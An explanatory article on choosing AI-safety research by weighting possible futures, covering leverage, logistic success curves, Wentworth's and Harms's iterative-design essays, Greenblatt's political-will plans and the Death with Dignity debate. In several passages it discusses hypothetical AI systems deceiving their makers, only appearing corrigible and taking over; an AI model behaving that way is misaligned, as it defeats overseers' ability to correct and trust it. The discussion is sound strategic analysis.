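# Aiming Research at Particular Possible Futures: Leverage, Partial Effects and Research That Takes Serial Time

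## Scenarios, probability and leverage

Aiming research at particular possible futures is a way of setting research priorities under uncertainty. The method is to list several ways the future might go, estimate how much a given project would improve the outcome in each, and weight those estimates by how likely each future is. The idea developed among people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects), and they have applied it mostly to the arrival of advanced AI. The reasoning is ordinary decision theory, and a funder of vaccine research could use it just as well.

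Suppose a funder can pay for one project-year (one researcher working for one year). One applicant would refine safety methods that already work on current AI systems. Another would develop methods for a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet. Which project does more good depends on which kind of system arrives, and the funder does not know that. The funder therefore needs to estimate how likely each future is and, separately, what each project would change in that future. Likelihood alone is a poor guide, because in the most likely future things may go well without the project that suits it, or so badly that the project cannot help.

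Most of the detailed examples involve transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole, for instance by doubling the worldwide rate of technological progress. A timeline is the length of time until AI reaches a stated level, such as being able to fully automate AI research. The terms "short" and "long" timelines mean little without dates. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes.

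### Terms and formula

A scenario is a description of one possible future that includes only the features relevant to the choice at hand. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses three scenarios, in which full automation of AI research and development arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each date stands for a broader set of conditions. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's and a current American front-runner very likely builds the decisive systems. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead.

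Writers on the subject often call scenarios "worlds" or "possible worlds." They mean ways the actual future might go, and the terms don't imply that futures that never happen exist somewhere else.

For the arithmetic to work, scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every future that the work could affect. Leaving out a scenario in which the project changes nothing does not affect the result. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), for example, leaves out the possibility that AI does not arrive within about seventy years, because current work probably matters less in that case.

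Each scenario s has a probability p(s), the funder's degree of belief that s will happen. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how to get such probabilities from a forecast over dates. He takes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and splits it by American presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms combined 24%. Ord considers it a clear mistake to plan only for the next term because it is the most likely. Such a plan would ignore 65% of the probability.

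Leverage is the expected difference a given piece of work makes if a given scenario is the actual one. In symbols, where the vertical bar reads "given":

L(s) = E[value of outcome | s, with the work] − E[value of outcome | s, without the work]

The expectation E is needed because the outcome is uncertain even within a scenario. Leverage depends on both the project and the scenario, so calling a scenario "high-leverage" means little without saying for whom and for what work. Forethought gives the example of outreach to high-school students, which is worth much less if full automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for cutting risk with techniques that are ready now are worth more if automation comes sooner.

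Marginal value is the gain from one more unit of work, such as the funder's project-year. It adds up the leverage of that unit over all scenarios, each weighted by its probability:

marginal value = Σ p(s) × L(s)

An example from Ord's own career illustrates the formula. He estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence, and that the chance of transformative AI arriving sooner is about 1 in 5. Suppose the book achieves nothing in the early scenario and an amount B in the later one. Its marginal value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × B, or 0.8B. The risk of being too late reduces the expected value by a fifth, which is modest if B is large. In an interview from July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for human-level AI), he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value to this risk.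 He argues that it can still easily be the better choice if its effect would otherwise be ten or a hundred times larger than that of the alternative. The size of the reduction depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, so on his distribution a book begun in 2026 would lose more than half its value.

The words "one more unit" matter too. A field can be extremely valuable as a whole while the next researcher to join it adds little. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a post from 2014, offers a simple model of this for research problems. A problem has a fixed difficulty, the total effort at which the solution arrives, and nobody knows what that total is, even to the nearest power of ten. If the difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, and every doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to bring the solution, then one more unit on top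 of a total of z adds a chance of about

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

A problem might need anything from 10 to 1,000 project-years of work. If other people will put in 20 project-years before the answer is needed, one extra project-year adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If they will put in 200, it adds about 0.11 points, even though the field's overall chance of success is 65% rather than 15%. The model is crude, as its author grants, and it assumes that a solution exists. If that is in doubt, these figures must be multiplied by the probability that the problem is soluble. The model still shows why a funder estimating leverage has to consider what everyone else will do in each scenario.

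### Likelihood, stakes and danger

People often mistake three other quantities for leverage. The first is the scenario's probability. Ord says in *Broad Timelines* that some of the disagreement over AI dates comes from people answering different questions. Those who talk about the next few years often mean that an early arrival has a decent chance and would matter enormously, while more conservative people reply that AI is more likely to take ten to twenty years. Both can be right. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, distinguishes which timelines are likelier from which ones people can affect more, and says the first question has had far more attention. A funder who lowers a project's leverage estimate because the scenario seems improbable, and then multiplies by the probability, has counted the improbability twice.

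Stakes are harder to separate from leverage because they are part of it. Where work changes the chance of a good outcome, leverage is that change multiplied by the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. If the work doesn't change the chance, its leverage is zero, however large the difference in value. Forethought applies this to AI takeover, treating the value of reducing takeover risk in a scenario as the reduction achieved times the value the future would have by default if no takeover happened. Suppose a project cuts the risk by 2 percentage points in one scenario, where the future it protects is worth 40 units, and by 1 point in another, where the future is worth 100. The leverage is 0.8 units in the first scenario and 1 unit in the second, so the smaller reduction is worth more. People arguing about timelines often compare risk reductions alone, which is safe only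 if the futures being protected are about equally good.

A high chance of disaster by default, before anyone adds the extra work, leaves a lot of room for improvement but doesn't show how much a project would improve things. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.05, a project could in principle add up to 0.95 but may add only a ten-thousandth. For some work, a high chance of disaster even lowers leverage. Efforts to make the future better after humanity has avoided a takeover help only if humanity does avoid it, so Forethought multiplies the improvement by the default chance of avoiding takeover.

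A 50% chance of success does not by itself show that research can change the outcome. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* proposes a thought experiment in which we run very many copies of present-day human civilisation, with slightly different starting conditions, and ask what fraction of the survivors flourish. That fraction can serve as a guide to tractability, meaning how readily effort shifts the outcome. If about half flourish, small differences sway the result, and research might be one of them. But someone may also put the chance at 50% because they don't know whether nearly all the copies would flourish or nearly none would. In that case, research may be able to change very little.

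### An example with three scenarios

The example below concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Its scenarios differ in how hard that problem turns out to be. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of a good outcome by default |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.05 |

"By default" means without the project-year that the funder is about to assign, but with all the work that others will do anyway. The stakes are equal in every scenario, with a good outcome counting as 1 and a bad one as 0, so a project's leverage is the amount by which it raises the chance in the last column. The overall chance of a good outcome, weighted by the probability of each scenario, is 0.59. The table has no column for leverage because leverage depends on the project, so the funder has to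 estimate it separately.

The AI company Anthropic divided the future in much this way in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In its optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, but it based this on judgement rather than measurement and gave no probabilities. In an intermediate scenario, it planned mainly to find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In a pessimistic one, it planned mainly to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and to raise the alarm. Other kinds of work may therefore have some leverage even in a scenario where technical fixes have almost none.

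Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which makes the probabilities hard to estimate, and they remain in dispute. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay, places the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. It argues that little of the evidence so far rules out a problem as hard as Apollo, and that the harder scenarios still deserve substantial probability.

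### Where the idea came from

Researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed this reasoning in 2014 and 2015. Toby Ord wrote about when work on existential risk does most good, and Cotton-Barratt followed with explicit models for risks whose dates are unknown. His basic equation was v(X) = p(X) × m(X), where p(X) is the probability of having to face problem X, m(X) is the probability that a marginal unit of work solves it, and v(X) is the expected value of that unit. This is one term of the sum above, with the stakes set to 1. He used "leverage" in a different sense, for work that is valuable because it leads to more work later, such as encouraging others to enter the field.

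The question came up again on internet forums in November 2020, when Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), published *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He asked what, apart from probability, should tilt people towards plans for early or late AI, and suggested that safety work might be more neglected if AI came early. His question separated likelihood from influence, but the discussion had no settled word for influence. In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor defined leverage as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a scenario, deliberately leaving out the scenarios' relative likelihood. They added that likelihood still matters when someone decides what to work on, and could outweigh a difference in leverage. Delaney, who cites their note, writes that people should in theory weight the impact of their actions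 across all timelines by how likely each one is.

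## The case for aiming at futures that research can decide

If a future will turn out well anyway, or badly whatever anyone does, research aimed at it changes nothing. This suggests an argument for choosing between projects:

1. In some scenarios, things go well without the extra work.
2. In some scenarios, things go badly despite the extra work.
3. Effort aimed at either is a waste.
4. So effort should go to the remaining scenarios, where the work can decide the outcome.

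This holds where leverage is exactly zero. But in the earlier example, the default chance of a good outcome is 0.95 in Easy and 0.05 in Hard, rather than 1 and 0, so a project could raise that chance in either. Premise 3 therefore overstates the case. A funder can conclude only that effort aimed at Easy or Hard may do less good, and would have to estimate how much less.

Premise 1 means that in Easy there is little left for one more safety project to fix. It doesn't mean that safety research is pointless there, since Easy may go well only because hundreds of researchers already work on safety.

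Premise 2 is also about a particular project. Raising the alarm, as Anthropic planned to do in its pessimistic scenario, might help where technical work can't. So someone who writes off a scenario needs reason to think that no available kind of work would change it.

### Four conditions for decisive research

Decisive research is research without which the outcome would have been bad and with which it is good. Four things have to be true of it:

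- The researchers succeed before the deadline, meaning the date after which the result can no longer affect the outcome.
- The result suffices to turn a bad outcome into a good one.
- The people who build or govern the technology use it.
- Nobody else would have produced it in time.

Research that produces a method for detecting whether an AI system is hiding its aims could still fail to be decisive for any one of four reasons. The method could arrive a year after companies have handed critical work to such systems. It could miss skilful deception and catch only clumsy attempts. It could need so much computing power that no company adopts it. Or a company's own staff might have found it three months later anyway.

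If the stakes are set at 1, the project's leverage through decisive success is the chance that all four conditions hold. Suppose the researchers have a 0.4 chance of finishing in time, a result that arrives in time has a 0.5 chance of being adequate, companies have a 0.5 chance of using an adequate result, and there is a 0.4 chance that nobody else would produce it. The leverage is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.04. Raising the chance of use from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase the leverage as much as raising the chance of finishing in time from 0.4 to 0.6, so a researcher may gain more by making a method easy to adopt than by improving it further.

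The last two conditions tend to conflict. Companies are most likely to use a method that solves a problem they already care about, but their own staff are also likely to work on that problem. If no company wants a method, none will duplicate it, but it may never be used.

### Three projects compared

Now suppose the funder can choose between three targeted projects, each designed to pay off in one scenario. The effects are again made up.

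| Project | Scenario it helps | Probability of scenario | Leverage there | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | Middle | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| C | Hard | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

None of the projects helps in the other two scenarios. Project B is the best choice even though Middle is the least likely scenario, because its leverage there is four times as large. Ranking scenarios by probability alone would have led to Project A. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post arguing that plans should cover many possible futures, ranks by probability, treating the first branches in a tree of possible futures as the most important because they have the greatest probability mass. That order is sensible for making sure a plan doesn't miss a likely future, but it doesn't show where one more project would do the most good.

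Project B's lead is not very secure. If the probability of Middle were 0.1 instead of 0.2, with the difference going to Hard, Project B would be worth 0.004, less than Project A. The same would be true if B's leverage were 0.02. Funders presumably can't usually tell a 2-point improvement from a 4-point one, and when they can't, they can't be sure which project is better.

Money spent on Project A would not be wasted either, since A is worth more than half as much as B. A funder with several project-years to assign would probably want both. If each further project-year in a scenario adds half as much as the one before, the first should go to Middle, adding 0.008, the second to Easy, adding 0.005, the third to Middle again, adding 0.004, and the fourth to Hard, adding 0.003. The argument for concentrating on Middle is therefore strongest for someone with one unit of work to give, such as a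 researcher choosing what to do next.

### The S-shaped success curve

The example simply assumed that Project B had the largest effect. There is a general reason to expect something like this, which comes from the way a chance of success might respond to effort. Let x stand for everything that favours a good outcome, added up on a single scale, and let p be the chance of one. The logistic curve relates them:

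p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The plot of p against x is a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat where p is close to 0 or 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at both 0.05 and 0.95. The same small push therefore raises p about five times as much at 0.5 as at 0.05 or 0.95. A push that lifts the chance from 0.50 to 0.54, as Project B does, would lift it from 0.95 to only about 0.957, or from 0.05 to about 0.058.

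One way to derive the curve is to suppose that success requires safety research to reach some threshold of quality, and that chance moves the final quality above or below what researchers aim for. The formula follows if this variation is logistic (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) and each project raises expected quality by the same amount. A project makes the most difference when expected quality is already near the threshold. If expected quality is far below the threshold, the research will almost certainly be inadequate even with one more project, and if it is far above, the research would have been good enough without the project.

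Here x is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches them out near zero and one, which makes small differences there easy to see (*Defence from extinction and log-odds*, 2021).

The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes a passage in which he puts humanity's prospects in the "basement" of the curve, where even doubling the chance of survival would take it only "from 0% to 0%". He thought that people facing such odds would lose heart if they counted percentage points, so he suggested counting gains in log-odds, a scale on which the curve becomes a straight line. He was not telling people to look for scenarios in the middle of the curve.

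Log-odds are a good measure of how strongly a project affects an outcome, and they help people with different expectations discuss that effect. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 99%. They could agree that a discovery halves the odds of catastrophe, and disagree only about the initial risk. The risk would then fall to about 11% by the first researcher's estimate, but only to about 98% by the second's.

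But log-odds are a poor measure of value. Suppose one strategy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to turn out to give 0.1% or 1%. The second is better, because it gives 0.55% overall. Averaging its log-odds gives the equivalent of about 0.32%, which makes it look worse. To decide where a project belongs, a funder has to convert back to probability, and then the flat ends of the curve matter again.

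The five-to-one ratio can guide a choice only if the project pushes equally hard in each scenario. A technique that works on present systems may push hard in Easy and not at all in Hard. Probability can also outweigh the ratio. If three projects, each aimed at one scenario, push equally hard there, multiplying the example's probabilities by the slopes gives 0.024 for Easy, 0.050 for Middle and 0.014 for Hard. Easy would overtake Middle only if it were more than about five times as likely as Middle.

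The logistic shape is an assumption, and the model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a very different answer. In that model, one more project-year adds ten times as much in a field with 20 project-years of work as in a field with 200. On the logistic curve, the larger field would have the steeper slope, 0.23 compared with 0.13. The models differ because one project-year is a twentieth of the work already planned in the smaller field and only a two-hundredth in the larger one. So a low chance of success is much less discouraging when hardly anyone has tried than when a great deal of work has already gone in.

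Estimating the value of a push also requires the default chance in each scenario, not just the average across them. Averaged over Easy, Middle and Hard, the chance of a good outcome is 0.59, and the slope of the curve at that point is 0.24. But the slopes in the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, average only 0.088, so using the overall chance would overestimate the value of a push nearly threefold. Most of the uncertainty behind the 0.59 is about which scenario is actual, and a research project can't change that.

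### Futures where trial and error fails

The best-known application of the argument to AI is probably John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reasons that if people can handle alignment this way, humanity probably survives. He concludes that the scenarios where AI kills everyone are generally those where trial and error fails, and that people who want to reduce the risk should mostly focus on them.

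Most of the essay describes ways it could fail. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first very powerful system has to be right on the first try, or a system might behave well to deceive its makers. Wentworth doesn't count either among the most robust failures, and he gives more space to ordinary ones. In one, a software executive pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently and nobody fixes it. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its behaviour, likewise corrects some faults and hides the rest.

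In other cases people don't know what to look for. Someone who asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator may never think to ask whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol did damage over decades that no laboratory test would have revealed. Some goals are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth quotes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, experiments can show which messages persuade a voter called Bob to vote for a candidate, but trial and error can't help Bob find out whether he should.

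These examples make a good case for the first premise, that trial and error could fail in AI. They give much less support to the second, that research would change the outcome where it fails. In the earlier table's terms, Wentworth gives a reason to move away from Easy but doesn't distinguish Middle from Hard. A funder who followed him might choose Project B, which is worth more than Project A, or Project C, which is worth less. He points to some things worth changing, above all training methods that hide faults, but he doesn't estimate how likely researchers are to find something better or how much it would help.

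The claim that humanity "probably" survives where trial and error works is also open to question. Trial and error takes time, and companies in a race might not go through enough rounds of it to fix the faults. Research that made testing faster might then decide the outcome, even though the faults were fixable in principle.

In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that trial and error works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is, and how often they can try again. Since most technical progress comes through iteration, the reader expected other approaches to be less effective, so problems more open to iteration might still be the better target. The reader added that researchers can restate a problem to make it testable. For example, they have posed the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows in a form that lets them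 propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. Someone replied that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is indeed one of the main lines of attack, and that this is the central reason interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) is so valuable.

The reply makes the argument more useful but also changes it. If interpretability research can make trial and error work where it would otherwise have failed, then "trial and error fails" isn't a fixed feature of a scenario. The funder would do better to describe scenarios by facts that the research can't alter, such as whether AI systems can hide their aims from today's methods. The research then has leverage in some of those scenarios. It is also quite possible that researchers will have only one chance with the final system but learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker ones.

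Max Harms returned to the question in October 2025 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He imagines a fairly powerful AI system, under human control for the moment, that is imperfectly corrigible, meaning it mostly accepts correction and shutdown. He asks whether careful people could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible. Harms thinks they would probably fail, and Wentworth is sure they would. Harms tentatively puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

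Harms calls the numbers rough, but if they are close to right, this scenario is worth taking seriously. On these estimates, cutting the risk from capability jumps by 10 percentage points would raise the overall chance of success by 1.5 points. The same cut in the risk from deception would add 2.25 points, and in the risk from confusion 3.75. Because success requires surviving all three dangers, a fixed reduction helps most when applied to the largest one.

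One critic answered Harms that training rewards a system for producing answers that look corrigible, but puts no direct pressure on how it reaches them. A system might learn to appear to search its own mind for bad motives without doing so. Harms compares this to a student who passes harder and harder algebra tests, including some with the teacher out of the room. Cheating is always possible, but each test is some evidence that the student understands. The critic thinks this reasoning mostly fails in practice, because people who substitute an easy measurement for a hard one usually misunderstand how the two are related. If the critic is right, more testing would fail the second condition for decisive research, because no number of results would be enough.

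### Futures sorted by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will governments and companies have to address the risk, from Plan A (the most) to Plan E (the least). Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with limited computing power, and under Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

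Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. After also considering how likely each level of political will is, he favours concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

A high remaining risk can't be the whole reason, or Plan E would come first. The logistic slope would also favour Plan E over Plan A, by 0.19 to 0.07. The four conditions suggest that it also matters whether anyone would use a result and whether someone else would produce it anyway. Under Plan E, hardly anyone would use a technical result, and Greenblatt assigns that case the work of increasing political will. Under Plan A, research would be well funded for years, so someone else would probably produce most of what one project could add. Under Plans C and D, there are people who would use a result but don't have enough time or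 staff to produce everything they need.

The plans changed in July 2026, when AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends Plan A. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, reports the odds that five of the six, including Eli Lifland, give each plan. It also reports Lifland's estimates of how likely each plan is to avoid takeover, assuming the attempt begins in early 2029.

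| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Five authors' odds of it happening | Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a verified slowdown, with AI research open to inspection | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | 8–25% | 45% |
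| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25–50% | 25% |

Plan E now covers anything below that 1%. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance, and puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, puts the risk much higher, at about 70% under Plan C and 90% under Plan D. If the logistic curve holds, the two should aim technical research differently. For Greenblatt, the slope is 0.25 under Plan D and 0.16 under Plan C, and Plan D is also the more likely of the two, so research for a small team in a racing company looks best. For Kokotajlo,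 the slope is 0.09 under Plan D and 0.21 under Plan C. He gives Plan D a 30% chance, so Plan C would be the better target for him if he thought it more than about 13% likely. These comparisons are rough, partly because the estimates for the two plans come from different parts of *AI 2040* and rest on slightly different assumptions.

Greenblatt earlier advised concentrating on Plans C and D. In a comment quoted by *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. A researcher who develops methods for Plan D takes the politics as given and tries to improve the outcome if Plan D happens, while a campaigner for Plan A tries to make Plan A more likely. The formula for marginal value holds the probabilities fixed, so it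 leaves out the campaigner's main effect.

That effect can be calculated separately by multiplying the probability moved from one plan to another by the difference between their chances of avoiding takeover. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points, and moving it from Plan D to Plan C raises it by 0.15. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better choice unless Plan C is more than about three times as easy to bring about. Plan C may well be that much easier, since it needs one company's consent, while Plan A needs two rival governments to reach an agreement and keep it.

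Critics dispute the outcome assigned to Plan A as well. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the objection that there aren't enough worlds in which the plan "turns losses into wins". It quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written because he expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying, since the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down frontier AI development, which he thinks has a better chance of working. If Soares is right, the outcome under Plan A depends less on how much alignment research gets done in the extra years than on whether leaders would respond to such evidence by stopping.

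## Working as if an uncertain assumption were true

A researcher who develops methods for Plan D has to picture a racing company in some detail, including how many of its staff work on safety and how many weeks they have before a release. Plan D may never happen, but a method designed for all the plans equally might not work well under any of them. So the researcher assumes Plan D and works out what would help under it.

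Assuming a scenario to design a project is different from assuming it to decide whether the project is worth doing. Suppose there are two possible designs for Project B, which pays off only in Middle. One would raise the chance of a good outcome there by 0.04 and the other by 0.03. The first is better whether the probability of Middle is 0.2 or 0.002, because the same probability multiplies both figures. But Project A pays off in Easy, so the choice between A and B does depend on the probabilities. If the probability of Easy stays at 0.5, B is worth more than A only while the probability of Middle is above 0.125.

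Ord can likewise write his book for readers in a world where transformative AI arrives late, and allow for an early arrival only when he decides whether the book is worth writing.

A designer can ignore the probability of Middle only if the designs have the same effects outside Middle. If the second design for Project B also added 0.005 in Easy, for example, it would be worth 0.0085 in total, compared with 0.008 for the first.

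### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions while deliberately assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He had found it hard to say what would help with advanced AI, because many actions that would help on one view of the future would do harm on another. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", in which a forecaster projects who would win an election held today.

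Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems by having people approve or disapprove of what they do on a wide range of tasks, and nobody can say much about what goes on inside them. Magma can delay deploying a system for 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying a similar but less safe one. Given these details, a planner can ask what Magma should do with the extra months, or what it should use a safe system for. Those questions are much easier to work on than how to make AI go well in general.

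Karnofsky didn't think the assumption was accurate. It puts transformative AI a year away in a world that still looks like today's, which implies a very abrupt change, and he expected a more gradual one. He meant to work out the simple case first and then ask how reality might differ. He also hoped people would repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from how the conclusions shifted. One reader thought the name "nearcasting" claimed too much, since nearcasting lacks nowcasting's record of successful forecasts.

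Karnofsky also argued for the exercise on the grounds that people would have little time to react if AI came soon, so thinking in advance would be especially useful. This is a claim about leverage, and a detailed scenario can't establish it. Eli Lifland and a colleague later worked through the Magma case and estimated what would happen if people doubled their efforts to reduce the risk. Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe and thought doubling the effort would cut the remaining risk by 3%, or 2.25 percentage points. His colleague's figures were 56% and 0.4%, or less than 0.2 points. Their estimates of what the extra effort would achieve differed more than tenfold, even though they assumed the same scenario.

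### Multiplied assumptions, comfort and harm

A detailed plan usually depends on several assumptions. If there are three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.3, the chance that all of them hold is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. To match Project A, a project-year spent on that plan would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by about 19 percentage points when all three hold. Very few project-years could do that. The chance that all three hold is higher if the assumptions tend to hold together. For example, if the second has a probability of 0.6 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.6 given the other two, it is 0.108.

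People can miss this because they add assumptions one at a time, and each looks like a reasonable simplification. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea. The number of assumptions is only a rough guide, though. Three assumptions with a probability of 0.9 each leave a combined probability of 0.73, much better than a single assumption at 0.3.

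People may also choose an assumption because it is comfortable. A researcher who has spent years learning one technique has an obvious motive to assume that the technique can solve alignment. An assumption adopted just to get started can also turn into a belief. After two years on a plan for Middle, a researcher may feel that its probability is higher than 0.2 without having learned anything new about it.

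The third problem is that a project can do harm in the scenarios the plan leaves out. Suppose a project would help a careful AI company stay ahead of its rivals. In Middle, where the company uses its lead for safety work, the project adds 0.05 to the chance of a good outcome. In Easy and Hard, it only speeds up the race and lowers that chance by 0.02. Its marginal value is 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.02, or −0.006, so it does harm on balance. Someone who looked only at Middle would still prefer it to Project B.

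The less likely the assumption, the less harm it takes to cancel the benefit. At a probability of 0.2, harm a quarter as large as the benefit is enough, and at 0.027, one thirty-sixth. An unlikely assumption is therefore a much safer basis for a project that would only waste its money if the assumption failed than for one that would change what companies or governments do.

### "Death with Dignity" and "play to your outs"

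The best-known argument over acting on unlikely assumptions began on 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant most of what followed. He thought humanity was very likely doomed, and he worried that people facing such odds might start planning for worlds where their plans could work and lose touch with the world they were in. For him, dignity included "mentally living in the world you think is reality", even if that world was sad.

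He still wanted people to try, and he told them to count their gains in log-odds, which he called "dignity". Failed attempts could be dignified too. In a passage quoted in Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, he imagines people who make a heroic effort to produce a warning of danger but have no time to adapt their method to the latest systems, and he considers this more dignified than if nobody had tried.

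Jeffrey Ladish replied that same month in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted Yudkowsky's strategy, given Yudkowsky's premises, but found the talk of dying demotivating. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come up, because trying to limit the damage usually just means losing more slowly.

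Ladish saw that this could encourage the habit Yudkowsky was warning against. He said that people shouldn't bet on one unlikely scheme, and that someone with no outs should spend their time looking for some. He distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. He argued that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

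The arithmetic supports him. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each with a probability of 0.3. A researcher who raises one of them to 0.4 raises the overall chance from 0.027 to 0.036. The gain is small, but the researcher loses nothing by taking the other two for granted, because if either fails, no work would have helped. If a comfortable assumption fails, however, there may still be other ways to succeed, and the researcher has done nothing to advance them.

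Ladish's advice depends on knowing which things are necessary, and several commenters doubted that anyone does. Magic players know what is in their deck, but one commenter wrote that in life people shouldn't assume that the outs they know of are "a significant proportion of all outs", or even that they are outs at all. Another pointed out that one out may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats nearly any special plan.

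Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival, with 1 percentage point coming from ways to survive that people can name and 4 points from everything else. A bold plan that doubles the first part adds 1 point. If it also cuts the second part by more than a quarter, it does more harm than good, and its supporters won't notice because they haven't thought of the possibilities it makes less likely. Karnofsky believed the second part was large. He later put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

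Ladish conceded that outs are very hard to find and that he didn't know of any, though he was working on things that an out might require. But he expected that in most futures where humanity survives, some people will have found outs and acted on them. He worried more about a shortage of good plans than about dangerous plans. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

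A commenter replied that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who took the advice the wrong way could outweigh the good done by many who took it well. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Others objected that a hundred people each playing to their own outs might work against one another, and that even the best out may improve the odds too little to justify the pain it causes. A drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the odds by 2 percentage points, but might not be if it improved them by 0.02 points.

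Ladish and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what to do than about whether people can plan around an unlikely win and still remember that it is unlikely. Ladish thought they could, while Yudkowsky expected them to forget. Neither offered more than anecdotes, but the commenters' point about unknown outs applies even to someone who never forgets the odds.

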